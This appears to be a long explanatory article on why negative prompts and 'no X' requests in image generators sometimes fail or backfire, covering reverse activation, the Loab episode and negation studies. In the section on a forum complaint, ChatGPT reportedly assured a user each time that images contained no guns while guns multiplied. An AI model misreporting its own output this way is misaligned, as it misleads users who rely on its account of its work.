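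Parts of the theory are still plausible. Web captions are often inaccurate, and the white house in Desai and Vasconcelos's experiment shows that excluding something apparently irrelevant can help. Captions probably matter too, given NovelAI's labels, but NovelAI seems to have chosen those labels deliberately, so they are not evidence of marketing clutter. To test the theory, someone could search the training captions for "New Mutants" on unrelated pictures, then generate faces from the same seeds with "mutant", "New Mutants" and "misshapen" in turn as the negative prompt. If the film were responsible, its title should improve the faces at least as much as "mutant" does.

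## Experiments in which an excluded object appears

A negative prompt can add the object it is meant to exclude. Ban and colleagues show an image without glasses. When they used "glasses" as the negative prompt for only the first three of 30 denoising steps, glasses appeared in the image. They call this "reverse activation". This result is better evidence of inversion than any of the complaints about InstantID, because the experimenters changed only the negative prompt.

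This result probably explains little about copied lists, because a negative prompt seems to create the object only if it stops early. A copied list normally applies from the first step to the last, and in the same experiment the object did not appear when the negative prompt was applied for longer.

### When a negative prompt starts to work

Ban and colleagues, who presented their work at the European Conference on Computer Vision in October 2024, mainly studied when a negative prompt takes effect. They used Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 steps throughout. They examined cross-attention, the part of the network that matches words to regions of the picture. It provides a heat map for each word at each step, showing where the network is placing an object such as "glasses".

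The heat map for "glasses" settled on the woman's face within the first four steps when the word was in the main prompt, but not until the eighth when it was in the negative prompt. The main prompt can affect the negative prediction only through the picture they share, which has no face in it at first. Adjectives showed a similar delay, with "rusty" matching the coin only after the coin had formed.

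The researchers then measured the delay with ten pairs of prompts and ten seeds. They divided the strength of the negative word's heat map by that of the most closely related word in the main prompt, for example "glasses" by "woman". For nouns, this ratio started near 1, peaked at the fifth step and then fell. For adjectives, it started below 1 and leveled off around the tenth step.

They think the noun curve arises because, in the earliest steps, the negative prediction places its object near the middle of the picture, whatever the main prompt describes. By about step 5, the prediction follows the picture's layout, and the subtraction starts to cancel the object in the right place. Once the object is gone, the negative word has little left to match.

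Removal fails if the heat map for the excluded object reaches the object's position too late. In one successful case, the heat map for a potted plant reached the plant's position between steps 4 and 7. In a failed case, the heat map reached the unwanted object only at step 8. By then the object was nearly complete, and subtracting the negative prompt changed only fine details.

### How subtracting an object can start one

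Ban and colleagues use the example of a tower against a plain sky. If the main prompt doesn't mention a tower, the model usually draws only sky. A tower first has to appear as a blurry outline, but such outlines are rare in training images, so the model tends to smooth a faint one back into sky. The researchers describe this as an energy barrier, because sky and finished towers are both likely pictures but the ones in between are unlikely.

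Suppose the negative prompt is "tower". The negative prediction contains a tower-like shape, which the guidance rule subtracts. The researchers argue that, on an even background, subtracting a tower pattern marks out a tower just as adding one would. Similarly, a stencil's shape is visible whether the paint goes inside it or around it.

At the next step, the network makes its positive prediction from this marked picture. Because it has learned what complete images look like, the prediction shifts toward a tower, even though the word still isn't in the main prompt. This is the inducing effect. While the negative prompt stays on, the subtraction outweighs this shift and no tower appears. If the negative prompt stops after a few steps, so does the subtraction, but the shift persists because each prediction closely resembles the one before it. The researchers call this persistence the momentum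 effect, and think it carries the outline over the barrier.

The guidance formula shows where the push changes sign. At a guidance scale of 7.5, it multiplies the positive prompt's prediction by 7.5 and subtracts 6.5 times the negative prompt's prediction. The numbers below are invented and represent how strongly each prediction points toward glasses.

| Situation | Positive | Prediction subtracted | Combined |
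|---|---|---|---|
| No negative prompt at any step | 0 | 0 (empty text) | 0 |
| "Glasses" excluded, early steps | 0.1 | 0.4 ("glasses") | 0.75 − 2.6 = −1.85 |
| Exclusion just removed | 0.1 | 0.1 (empty text) | 0.75 − 0.65 = +0.1 |

In the last row, the empty-text prediction leans the same way as the positive prediction because the network makes both from the same marked picture.

While the exclusion is on, the combined push is toward glasses only if the positive value exceeds 6.5/7.5, or about 87 percent, of the negative value. In this example, the negative value is 0.4, so the positive value would have to exceed about 0.35. Removing the exclusion replaces the 0.4 with a much smaller number, so a positive value of 0.1 is enough.

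A negative prompt's early push can be strong even though there is nothing to remove. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* explains that the pull toward a described picture tends to grow with distance from it. A negative prompt reverses this pull, so it tends to push strongly when the unwanted thing is nowhere near forming. In a one-dimensional toy example, this made negative prompting fail completely, though the paper cautions that the failure may be less severe with images. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) also report in *Concept Removal Guidance* that a fixed-strength push distorts harmless details when the excluded concept is absent.

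### How well the evidence supports this explanation

Ban and colleagues show reverse activation in two examples but don't report how often it happens. It could be common, or it could occur only with a few random seeds.

They tested the inducing effect more widely, using five pairs of prompts with ten seeds per pair. They measured how far the positive predictions pointed in the direction of the negative prediction, with and without the negative prompt. On average, they pointed further in that direction with the negative prompt, as the explanation requires. But the test didn't count how many finished images contained the object. It also used the whole negative prediction as the direction, including everything it shares with any other prediction for the same noisy picture. Subtracting the empty-text prediction first would have isolated the object better.

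The evidence for momentum is weaker. Over the first 25 steps, the similarity between consecutive predictions reached 99.5 percent for objects such as a backpack and a ceiling fan. But the picture changes little from one step to the next, so we would expect the network's noise estimates to be similar whether or not an object was forming. This similarity therefore doesn't show that the part of the prediction specific to the object persists.

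There is little other research to check this against. In 2025, *VSF* counted only three studies of negative guidance that changes during generation, including this one. *VSF* repeats the finding about reverse activation without retesting it.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Physical Plausibility in Video Generation by Reasoning the Implausibility*, used negative prompts to exclude physically impossible events from the output of newer video models, including Wan2.1-14B and CogVideoX-5B. They agree that suppression comes late, but argue that this is because the positive and negative predictions hardly differ while the picture is mostly noise. That would make the early push weak rather than strong.

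The disagreement may come partly from the prompts. Hao and colleagues deliberately kept the same objects and scene in the main and negative prompts. For a video of vapor condensing on cold glass, the negative prompt described the same glass covered in droplets from the start. Two such similar prompts should produce similar layouts, and so similar early predictions. The negative prompt "glasses" has less in common with a main prompt that never mentions them. Even a weak push from the negative prompt could also matter if it comes before the layout is settled, but nobody seems to have compared the two cases in one model.

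### Delayed negative prompts

The best time to apply a negative prompt should be in between if early exclusion disturbs the layout and late exclusion misses the object. Ban and colleagues tested this by varying the step at which the negative prompt began and counting how many consecutive steps it needed to remove an object. In one example, it needed about ten steps when it began at the first step and about four when it began at the sixth. After step 11, it could no longer remove the object. They chose steps 5 to 15 as their default.

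The researchers then ran a larger test using 1,000 prompts from each of six collections of image and video descriptions, with five seeds per prompt. GPT-4V, a model that can interpret images, listed the objects in each original picture. The researchers generated the picture again with one of those objects in the negative prompt, either for all the steps or only for the middle ones.

| Measure | Negative prompt at all steps | Delayed negative prompt |
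|---|---|---|
| Object removed, judged by GPT-4V | 63.46% | 54.16% |
| Object removed, judged by people | 80.35% | 65.11% |

The paper's caption labels these columns the other way round, but the paper also reports that the delayed method's success rate is about 85 percent of the baseline's, as measured by GPT-4V, so the delayed method must have the lower rate.

Delaying the negative prompt made removal less reliable but kept more of the rest of the picture. GPT-4V judged the delayed version closer to the original than the all-steps version in about 83 percent of comparisons, and people did so in about 88 percent. That makes delay a good choice for deleting a potted plant from a room the user likes, but a worse one for making sure that a picture contains no nudity.

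Research on safer image generation has found the same trade-off. *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions* (2025) steered images with a learned safety direction and found that starting early had more influence but changed the picture's subject. Starting at step 15 of 50 worked best overall, although the best starting point varied between prompts. *Set You Straight* (2025), which retrains a model to forget a concept, also concentrates on the middle and late steps to preserve the early structure. *Safe Latent Diffusion* recommends waiting 5 to 20 steps before applying its safety guidance, but its most aggressive setting, which doesn't wait, left the fewest inappropriate images.

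The large test of delayed prompts cannot be used to estimate how common reverse activation is. Every excluded object was already in the original picture, so a failure meant that the object had remained, not that the negative prompt had created it.

### A complaint about mismatched eyes

A user of Scenario, an image-generation service, described what sounds like a very similar problem in a feedback post titled *negative prompts do the opposite*. The eyes in the user's photographic art looked "a little weird", so the user excluded gooey eyes, crossed eyes, lazy eye, poorly drawn eyes and heterochromia (eyes of two different colors). The user reported that the pictures got worse and that heterochromia, which had not been a problem before, now appeared in at least 15 percent of the output.

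This is much weaker evidence than the glasses example. The post doesn't name the model or give any seeds, and "15 percent" could mean three pictures out of 20. The number of earlier pictures also matters, because if 15 percent had mismatched eyes all along, a batch of ten would contain none about one time in five. With 20 pictures, the chance would be about 4 percent. The user may also have started checking eye color only after thinking of the word.

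Even if the increase was real, "heterochromia" may not have caused it. The user added five terms at once, and the other four also affect eyes. Reverse activation doesn't explain the increase well, because the post doesn't mention stopping the exclusion early. Leakage would be a simpler explanation if the service added the excluded words to the main prompt.

### Using exclusions to get unusual images

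Golan and colleagues use growing lists of exclusions to try to produce strange new pets, bags and buildings. They suggest that the inducing effect, though a nuisance when removing objects, is an advantage here because it can push the picture toward unexplored possibilities.

In a study, 25 participants rated the novelty of the pictures at 4.55 out of 5, compared with 1.75 when Stable Diffusion 3.5 was simply asked for something creative. They found the objects almost as recognizable as members of their category, at 4.50 against 4.89. Lists written in advance were much less effective at producing unfamiliar objects. When GPT-4o supplied 10 to 28 common types of object to exclude from the first step, it could not identify about 10 percent of the resulting objects, compared with 40 percent for the best adaptive version.

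But the researchers counted how often the result was unfamiliar, not how often an excluded cat appeared because of the exclusion, so they didn't measure the inducing effect. Ordinary suppression could explain the results, since a negative prompt that excludes cats is supposed to move the result away from them.

One of their tests is more relevant to reverse activation. They found that the system needed to run for only the first 10 to 15 of 28 steps, and then it cleared the negative prompt. The designs stayed unusual, which the researchers attribute to momentum. If stopping an exclusion early usually brought the object back, familiar pets and bags should have returned.

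Momentum therefore has to explain both why the glasses appeared and why the familiar objects did not. The two results may be compatible, since ten steps may be enough to settle on a different object, whereas three may leave only an outline. The main prompt also differed. "A new type of pet" already calls for an animal, so the exclusion was redirecting an object that would have formed anyway. Still, an explanation that fits both outcomes needs to be tested by using it to predict which one will occur.

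### Guns, nudity and newer models

A gun is a reasonable candidate for reverse activation. Like glasses, it is a compact object with a recognizable outline, and a portrait against a blank wall has room for one. Someone could test this by excluding "gun" for the first three steps, for all steps, or not at all, and comparing how many guns appear in each condition across several hundred seeds. Ban and colleagues report no such test.

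Nudity is harder to predict. It is usually a property of a body the main prompt already calls for, so there may be no separate object to start as an outline. "Naked" is also an adjective, and in the paper's measurements adjectives had little influence until the thing they described had formed. Both of the paper's examples of reverse activation involve objects. A noun such as "breasts" might behave more like "glasses", but that is a guess.

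The available evidence suggests that negative prompts applied throughout image generation suppress what they exclude. *Safe Latent Diffusion* tested a negative prompt of 20 terms, including "nudity" and "weapons", on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The share of inappropriate images fell from 35 to 12 percent for prompts in its sexual category and from 43 to 24 percent for prompts in its violence category, which covers much more than guns. The researchers had chosen prompts that were likely to produce such images, so they tested whether the negative prompt removed them, and harmless prompts might behave differently. A few prompts could also have become worse while the average improved.

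The exact step numbers probably won't transfer to newer models, because three steps are a tenth of a 30-step run but most of a four-step one. Stable Diffusion 3.5 also predicts a direction of change instead of noise. It still combines the positive and negative predictions with the same rule, though, so something like the inducing effect is still possible.

Newer models can also draw unwanted things because of leakage rather than reverse activation, as happened in one test of FLUX-dev, an image model from Black Forest Labs. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) added "without" and the name of an unwanted thing to the model's main prompt. Some pictures then contained the thing when the original had not, and a score for keeping it out fell from 14.38 to 3.88.

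Reverse activation may become more relevant as people vary negative prompts during generation. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) includes instructions for scheduling negative prompts over 50 steps. One example leaves the negative prompt empty until step 3, which should avoid the problem. Another starts with "extra people, cluttered" and switches to "fused bodies, extra limbs" at step 3, so "extra people" is in the negative prompt for only the first three steps, as "glasses" was.

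## Loab: disturbing images from negative weights

In most of the cases so far, a main prompt gave the generator something to draw. In April 2022, the Sweden-based artist Steph Maj Swanson, known online as Supercomposite, gave an image generator only a text to exclude, with a weight of −1. This led to several pictures of a distressed-looking woman, whom she called Loab. When she mixed Loab with other images, some of the results were extremely gory.

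The negative weights probably contributed less to the disturbing images than the story suggests. They produced the first portraits, most of which looked fairly normal. The gore came from mixing images, and the artist chose which pictures to mix again and which to post.

### From Brando to Loab

Supercomposite (2022) told the story in a Twitter thread that September. Her first prompt was "Brando::-1", where the number after the colons is the weight. The result looked like a logo, with a city skyline and the words "DIGITA PNTICS". She wondered whether the opposite of the logo would be Marlon Brando, so she entered "DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo::-1". The pictures all seemed to show the same older woman, with triangular red patches on her cheeks.

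*Loab* (Waite, 2022), an article based on an interview with the artist, reports that there were four of these pictures. One looked like an album cover, and its title gave Loab her name. The Premier Daily reports second-hand that the artist ran the prompt several times and kept getting the woman. The thread doesn't give the number of runs, which matters because four similar pictures from one run would be much weaker evidence than the same face in ten separate runs.

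This resembles displacement, because steering away from a logo led to something nobody had requested. Neither prompt mentioned a woman, blood or fear, so it isn't inversion.

The gore began when the artist combined the original picture of Loab with a friend's generated picture of a glass tunnel surrounded by angels, using no text. She posted two of the goriest results and withheld the most disturbing, which showed dismembered, screaming children. She then fed the results back in, sometimes with three or four other images at once, until she had at least a thousand pictures influenced by Loab. Loab was still recognizable when she was turned into the video game character Kirby, a bee and, with a text prompt, a blue-cheeked alien from *Avatar*.

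### Why an "opposite" has no fixed meaning

No single picture is most different from Marlon Brando. The candidates could include pictures of a woman, an unknown man, an empty beach or a logo. The artist describes a negative weight as a request for a picture that looks as different from the prompt as possible, but the guidance rule doesn't compare these candidates. The result depends on the reference point, the strength of the push, the starting noise and the model.

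Taking the opposite twice does not necessarily lead back to the start, either, partly because the second prompt described the logo in four words, which left out most of what was in the picture. The geometry of the model's latent space, an internal map that places similar things close together, may also matter. *'Haunted' AI* (Pfefferkorn and Sunde, 2023) compares this space to a globe, where every point has exactly one opposite, whose own opposite is the original point. If the comparison held here, the second prompt should have produced something like Brando.

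A rectangular room may be a better comparison. From almost anywhere in the room, the farthest point is one of the four corners, and the farthest point from that corner is the one diagonally across. In *Loab an AI horror story*, Read reports a similar argument by Matthew Skala, that many starting points in a space share a few farthest points. This could explain why unrelated negative prompts might lead to the same picture but, as Skala points out, not why the picture would be of Loab or why she is so unpleasant.

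There is also little evidence that negative prompts converge in this way. The artist's two prompts produced a logo and a woman, which have nothing obvious in common. No Film School's *Meet Loab, the AI Demon Now Haunting the Internet* quotes a *Forbes* report that Loab does not appear for every negative prompt.

Read adds that if a generator is optimized for pleasant pictures, a negative weight may tend to produce unpleasant ones. That might explain a sad face, but not a skyline logo, which isn't especially unpleasant. It doesn't directly explain the gore either, since the artist produced the first gory scenes by mixing images without any text.

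### A worked example of overshoot

A simple calculation shows how subtraction can push a picture well beyond the normal range. Suppose a single number describes each picture. Pictures that match the main prompt form a bell curve centered on 0, and excluded pictures form another centered on 0.5. Both have a spread (standard deviation) of 1, so they mostly overlap. The guidance scale is 7.5.

Someone might expect the opposite of 0.5 to be −0.5. But the guidance rule gives the excluded curve a weight of −(7.5 − 1), or −6.5, so the center of the guided pictures is:

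−(7.5 − 1) × 0.5 = −3.25

Only about one in 1,700 of the pictures that match the main prompt would normally be that far out in this direction.

The result also depends on how varied the excluded pictures are. A bell curve's precision is 1 divided by the square of its spread, so a narrow curve has high precision. Guidance combines the two curves' precisions with the same weights, 7.5 and −6.5.

| Spread of excluded pictures | Combined precision | Center of guided pictures |
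|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7.5 − 6.5/1.21 = about 2.1 | about −1.3 |
| 1 | 7.5 − 6.5/1 = 1 | −3.25 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 − 6.5/0.81 = about −0.5 | none |

A bell curve must have a positive precision. When the combined precision is negative, the curve becomes a valley, and pictures score higher the farther they are from the bottom, so they have no stable center to settle around. A small change in spread, from 1 to 0.9, is enough to cause this.

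A negative weight with no positive subject can resemble the last row. The empty text replaces the main prompt and covers pictures of every kind, while "Brando" covers a much narrower group. But the strength of the push in the artist's generator is unknown, because the guidance scale can't be determined from a weight of −1.

This simplifies real sampling. Describing a picture takes thousands of numbers, and real groups of pictures don't form neat bell curves. A sampler also takes a limited number of steps and starts from heavy noise, which hides most of the difference between the two groups. If we apply the guidance rule in very small steps to noisy versions of the curves in the last row, the center ends up at about −5.6 instead of moving away forever.

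The example probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary negative prompts, which often give usable pictures at a scale of 7.5. Overshoot is still enough of a problem that researchers have developed methods to limit the push. The model has few training examples to guide it in an extreme region, so a garbled logo or a strange face would not be surprising, though nobody could predict this particular woman from the arithmetic.

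### A failed attempt to repeat it

The artist has not publicly named the generator. In Vice's *Why Does This Horrifying Woman Keep Appearing in AI-Generated Images?*, she declines to say which model she used. She named it to a reporter for PC Gamer's *AI image generator births the horrific 'first cryptid of the latent space'* but asked for the name to be kept secret because many of the images were so gory. Smithsonian Magazine's *Who Is the Woman Haunting A.I.-Generated Art?* (2022) says she withheld the name because she didn't want to start a trend of people making gory pictures with her tools.

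A user tried to repeat the second prompt in a Stable Diffusion demo on Hugging Face and described the result in a discussion titled *DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo :: -1*. The demo ignored the "::-1", with or without a space before it, and drew the logo. The user concluded that the artist's account was "highly suspect".

This attempt shouldn't count as evidence against the artist's account, because the demo never applied a negative weight. The model was probably different too, since the artist says she found Loab in April 2022 and Stable Diffusion wasn't publicly released until August. Another user replied that the whole story was made up, citing Wikipedia, but the first user answered that the Wikipedia article doesn't support this.

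The same discussion suggests that the artist used Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Midjourney does use the double colon, as its *Multi-Prompts & Weights* explains, but that doesn't prove which tool she used. Midjourney now requires the weights in a prompt to add up to more than zero, so "Brando::-1" on its own gives an error. Adding a positive subject with a larger weight would avoid the error, but it would be a different experiment. The Premier Daily quotes the artist as telling CNET that the software had changed and the exact technique no longer worked. This would fit Midjourney's rule, but it could also fit changes in other programs.

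In Stable Diffusion, a user can get closer to what she describes by leaving the main prompt empty and entering "DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo" as the negative prompt. At a guidance scale of 7.5, this is equivalent to a pure negative weight with a scale of 6.5. Failing to find Loab this way would still be little evidence about another model. But running many unrelated negative prompts would show whether they often lead to the same few pictures, and whether those pictures are disturbing.

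The artist has also said that Loab exists in several models. The one piece of evidence in her thread is that a new version of Stable Diffusion, which makes variations of an image, recognized Loab very consistently. But that program starts with a picture supplied by the user, so the result shows that a second model can copy Loab's face, not that a negative weight would produce it in that model.

### The ghost story and the plain account

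Much of the press coverage described Loab as a supernatural being. PetaPixel's *The Same Frightening Woman Keeps Appearing in AI Generated Images* calls her a "terrifying demon". PC Gamer calls her a cryptid, a creature like Bigfoot that people claim to have seen but science doesn't recognize. Vice asks whether she is a presence within the system or just "smoke and mirrors".

The artist encouraged this by writing that Loab "haunts every image she touches". But she told Waite that Loab "isn't really haunted, of course". The Premier Daily quotes her as saying she "embellished the creepiness" but described the process accurately.

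Pfefferkorn and Sunde compare the coverage of Loab to the reception of spirit photography. In the 1860s, the American photographer William Mumler claimed to photograph the dead, and many people who had lost relatives in the Civil War wanted to believe him. Pfefferkorn and Sunde find that journalists generally knew Loab was a product of data but still slipped into treating her as a being.

To make the images that made Loab famous, the artist had usually supplied a picture of Loab or an image derived from it, though the supernatural version of the story suggests that she appeared in unrelated pictures on her own. As Read points out, it isn't very surprising that parts of a creepy-looking woman persist when someone keeps combining her picture with others.

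The artist's best reply is her comment to PC Gamer that most celebrities become more distorted when a generator reworks their pictures, while Loab stays much the same over several generations. But celebrities are a poor comparison, because people know what a celebrity looks like and notice small errors, whereas Loab has no real face to compare with the copies. The model had also generated Loab's face itself, so it could already produce that face easily.

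The gore is harder to explain, but the input may have contributed. Pfefferkorn and Sunde describe the first picture in the thread as a figure with blacked-out eyes and a scarred neck, next to what looks like a distorted stuffed animal in a cast. If the artist mixed this picture or a similar one with others, the input already contained signs of injury and childhood. The generator may also have learned to associate faces like Loab's with horror. The artist thinks so, and Smithsonian Magazine quotes her as saying that the AI had "made an association it shouldn't have".

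Selection could have made a modest tendency look overwhelming. If only one mixture in 20 came out gory, a thousand pictures would still include about 50 gory ones, enough for a frightening thread. Choosing the gory pictures for the next round of mixing would also raise the rate in later rounds. The true rate is unknown. The artist withheld some of the worst pictures, so the thread may understate how extreme the results could be. Smithsonian Magazine notes that nobody knows whether she also got milder pictures with some of Loab's features.

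The later prompts are mostly missing as well. One that she posted combines words for vivid color with an earlier output of "Loab Angel - Mindfreak - Larval form". If those words were themselves a prompt, she was deliberately asking for something strange by then. Editing is a less likely explanation, because she says in The Mary Sue's *Meet Supercomposite, Creator of The AI Demon Loab* that she often retouches her work but left the images in the main part of the Loab story as they were.

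An extreme region of the model, followed by selection, therefore seems enough to explain the images, even if every step happened as the artist describes. A useful test would be to mix a generated portrait of a different, equally sad woman without scars with the same images at the same settings. If Loab's picture produced gore much more often, something about it would need explaining. If both portraits often produced gore, it would probably have more to do with the mixing or with how the model treats sad older women in general.

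## Requests for no guns that produced guns

A user complained on OpenAI's developer forum that DALL-E, the company's image generator, kept adding guns to a picture that was supposed to have none. The user wrote in *Why wont DallE listen/comply?* that the number of guns rose from one to about seven as they repeated the request. Each time, the chatbot said there were no guns. The user eventually reached their image generation limit.

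The thread's exact start date is unknown, but its number suggests roughly mid-2024. It began before February 7, 2025, when curt.kennedy (2025) replied in *Unable to generate image*, a thread with a higher number.

The report is decent evidence that this can happen, but not of how often it does. The post doesn't include the exact prompts or describe the scene. If the user wanted a battlefield or a bank robbery, guns might have appeared without any mention of them. The count could also have risen by chance, because each attempt produced a new picture, and people are more likely to complain when the count goes from one gun to seven than when it goes from seven to one. To find out whether mentioning guns was responsible, the user would have needed several pictures from the same request without the mention.

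### Why "no guns" can produce guns

The user put the exclusion in the request itself, so the likely problem is leakage. In a similar case, asking for a man without a mustache made the mustaches more prominent. Stable Diffusion Art suggests that the model failed to connect "without" to "mustache" and processed only "man" and "mustache". According to *VSF*, asking for a scientist who is not wearing glasses sometimes produces glasses more often than asking for just a scientist, though it gives no figures.

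Part of the explanation is that people usually caption what is in a picture, not what is missing. In *Know "No" Better*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) searched the 414 million captions in LAION-400M, a collection of web images that developers have used to train public versions of CLIP. Only 0.70 percent contained a negation word such as "no" or "without", and many of those captions did not describe the image. One caption, for a picture of ribs, read "You will NOT fail with this technique". A text encoder trained on such captions has many chances to learn that "gun" goes with pictures of guns, but few to learn how "no" changes what a picture should show.

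CLIP's training method also does little to teach it negation. CLIP learns by matching images to captions within a large batch, and *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that a batch rarely contains two captions with the same content but a different structure. If no other caption in the batch mentions a man and a gun, the model can match "a man without a gun" to the right image while ignoring "without".

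Park and colleagues tested the result by showing CLIP photos of faces with two captions each, such as a person wearing glasses and a person not wearing glasses. Across 40 attributes, it averaged 60.8 percent accuracy, when guessing would give 50. On one set of multiple-choice questions in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025), CLIP scored 82 percent when the right answer described what was in the picture and 3 percent when it described what was absent. Rather than guess at random, which would have scored much higher than 3 percent, the model tended to choose statements that an object plainly in the image was absent, presumably because the object's name matched.

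The encoder does keep some information about the "no", though. *Not Just What's There* (2026) found that CLIP places a sentence and its negation close together, but not in the same spot. In *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the output that four text encoders, including two versions of CLIP, pass to the image model. The classifier could distinguish prompts like "with no book in sight" from "with a book in sight" at least 95 percent of the time.

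One of those encoders, Qwen2.5-VL, can also answer questions. When the researchers asked it whether the excluded object would be visible, it correctly answered no for every such prompt. Qwen-Image, the generator that uses this encoder, still drew the object in 64 percent of the pictures.

So the network that draws the picture probably also contributes to the problem. The three open models that Huang and colleagues examined gave an excluded object's name about 80 to 85 percent as much attention as when the prompt asked for the object. They also gave words such as "no" less attention than ordinary words. Attention is only a rough guide to what a network uses, but these results are what we would expect if the models treated "no guns" as a slightly weaker request for guns.

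Replacing the encoder has had mixed results. Park and colleagues trained a version of CLIP on more captions with negation and put its text encoder into Stable Diffusion 1.4. The share of pictures that showed the subject and left out the excluded thing rose from 29.5 to 44.9 percent. But when Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues tried the new encoder with Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *NegT2IBench* (2026), accuracy on prompts with one negated statement rose only from 44.1 to 44.3 percent.

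The two tests used different prompts, and Elfatairy and colleagues also changed the guidance scale between runs. The larger gain is less certain because Park and colleagues measured it with mPLUG, an automatic judge whose answers matched people's poorly in the later study.

### How ChatGPT may have repeated the word

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* explains that ChatGPT rewrites the user's text before DALL-E 3 receives it. A request for no guns could therefore become a longer prompt that again mentions guns. Each complaint also added another mention of guns to the conversation, which might explain why the guns multiplied. ChatGPT could have written its confirmations by restating the request, without checking the picture. But the user didn't post the rewritten prompts, so this explanation is a guess.

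Huang and colleagues gave two prompt rewriters 200 requests that excluded an object, such as a bathroom with "no horse anywhere in the scene". Ideogram's rewriter removed the object's name from 95 percent of the prompts. Qwen-Image's rewriter restated the exclusion in 98 percent of them, with sentences like "No toilet is visible in the frame".

The researchers then generated pictures with five open models. The object appeared in about 0 percent of the pictures when the prompt no longer named it, and in 35 percent when the prompt restated the exclusion. Qwen-Image's failure rate rose from 64 percent without its own rewriter to 81 percent with it.

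The comparison between 0 and 35 percent leaves out eight prompts that exclude an object normally found in the scene, such as a keyboard beside a laptop. Deleting "guns" from a battlefield prompt might therefore work less well than deleting "horse" from a bathroom prompt.

Nobody seems to have tested whether repeating an exclusion over a conversation makes more of the object appear. In the closest test, Huang and colleagues took prompts that already mentioned an object and added a sentence saying that it should not appear. For comparisons such as "as fierce as a tiger", the object appeared in 66 percent of the open models' pictures with the extra sentence and 54 percent without it. For things that a person in the scene was only imagining or remembering, the rate barely changed. An extra "no" can evidently make an object appear more often, but an increase from one gun to seven would be a much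 larger effect.

### Do newer image generators still fail?

Many image generators draw things they are told to leave out, though the best commercial ones have improved a lot on simple requests. Huang and colleagues tested eight generators. The last five in the table are open models that anyone can download.

| Generator | Drew the excluded thing, template prompts | Drew the excluded thing, real users' prompts |
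|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 2% | 28% |
| Ideogram v3 | 8% | 55% |
| Nano Banana | 12% | 38% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 34% | 69% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 43% | 70% |
| OmniGen2 | 51% | 67% |
| Qwen-Image | 64% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 64% | 70% |

The researchers also replaced the object's name with a blank in the template prompts, and the object then appeared in at most 3 percent of any generator's pictures. The forum report lacks this comparison. In the open models, naming an object to exclude it made it many times more likely to appear, which is strong evidence of leakage. GPT-Image-1.5 drew the object in 2 percent of pictures whether or not the prompt named it.

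The commercial generators rewrite prompts internally, and OpenAI and Google don't reveal the rewritten text. The generators' low rates of showing the unwanted object may therefore come from a rewriter that deletes the object's name rather than from an image model that correctly follows "no".

Real users' prompts were harder because they mostly excluded features that would normally be present, such as a nose or shoelaces. A soldier's rifle is probably this kind of feature, unlike a horse in a bathroom. These results come from only 62 prompts, with one picture per generator. A human check suggested that the automatic grader was too strict and that the overall failure rate was about 51 percent, not 60.

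*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found an even higher failure rate. It used 916,272 images generated from pairs of prompts, such as a rural road with an ambulance and a rural road without one. In a sample from two open models, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512, people still saw the excluded thing in 87 percent of the images meant to leave it out. The sample included properties and positions as well as objects, which may partly explain the high figure.

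The title of that study seems to contradict the blank-word result because the two studies made different comparisons. Gautam and colleagues compared "no lamp" with "a lamp" and almost never found a lamp in the "no lamp" picture but not in the other. Huang and colleagues compared "no lamp" prompts with prompts that didn't name the object. A request for no guns could therefore produce fewer guns than a request for guns, but far more than a prompt that doesn't mention them.

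In Gautam and colleagues' automatic scoring, GPT-Image-1.5 and Nano Banana responded to negation more than three times as strongly as the open models given the same prompts. The two still scored only about 0.09, where 1 is perfect, although successful exclusions earned less credit under this scoring than from people. Midjourney v7 did no better than the open models, but the test put the exclusion in the sentence rather than in Midjourney's separate field for exclusions.

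Image models also have difficulty excluding a property. Elfatairy and colleagues generated 211,200 images with eleven open model set-ups and found that nine did worse on prompts with one negated statement than on prompts with one positive statement. For colors, average accuracy fell from 85.0 percent for prompts like "a red cup" to 31.3 percent for prompts like "a non-red cup".

Common quality scores may have helped this problem persist. Huang and colleagues compared pairs of pictures made by the same model from the same "no" prompt, where only one picture contained the excluded object. CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, was higher for the picture with the excluded object 75 percent of the time. A developer who used such a score to choose between models could favor the one that produces excluded objects more often.

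None of these three studies reports separate results for weapons. Gautam and colleagues mention a weapon-free scene as a case where failure would matter, and the gun in Huang and colleagues' title refers to Chekhov's advice to playwrights. None of the three tested DALL-E, but Gautam and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Conwell and colleagues that included DALL-E 3 and found that prompts with negation failed most often. Some of the commercial results may be out of date because Ideogram's settings guide now lists version 4.5.

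### Describing what should be there instead

The first reply to the forum user recommended removing the "no" phrases and describing the desired picture in more detail. Ideogram's *Handling Negatives* gives the same advice and suggests asking, "If this thing wasn't there, what would I see instead?" For example, "no cars on the street" becomes "a quiet pedestrian-only street". Ideogram's rewriter, Magic Prompt, is on by default and often makes this change itself.

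The rewriter experiment is good evidence for leaving the word out. Gautam and colleagues' results also support replacing it with an ordinary opposite. FLUX.2 scored 0.058 on prompts that used an opposite, such as "dirty" for "clean", and 0.027 on prompts with phrases like "no streetlights". Both scores are low, and some of the difference may come from the scoring.

The forum user didn't say what the picture showed, so this example assumes a soldier guarding a gate. The expectations below are inferences from these studies, not test results.

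| Prompt | What to expect |
|---|---|
| A soldier guarding a gate, no guns | "Soldier" and "guns" could both bring in a weapon |
| An unarmed soldier guarding a gate | The word "guns" is gone, but the model still has to handle "un-" |
| A soldier guarding a gate | Nothing names a weapon, but many pictures of soldiers include rifles |
| A soldier in dress uniform at a gate, holding a folded flag in both hands | The flag takes the place of a rifle |

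"Unarmed" may fail in the same way as "no guns", even though it looks like a positive description. In Gautam and colleagues' test, FLUX.2 handled prefixes such as "un-" hardly better than "no". "Arms folded" is also risky, since "arms" can mean weapons.
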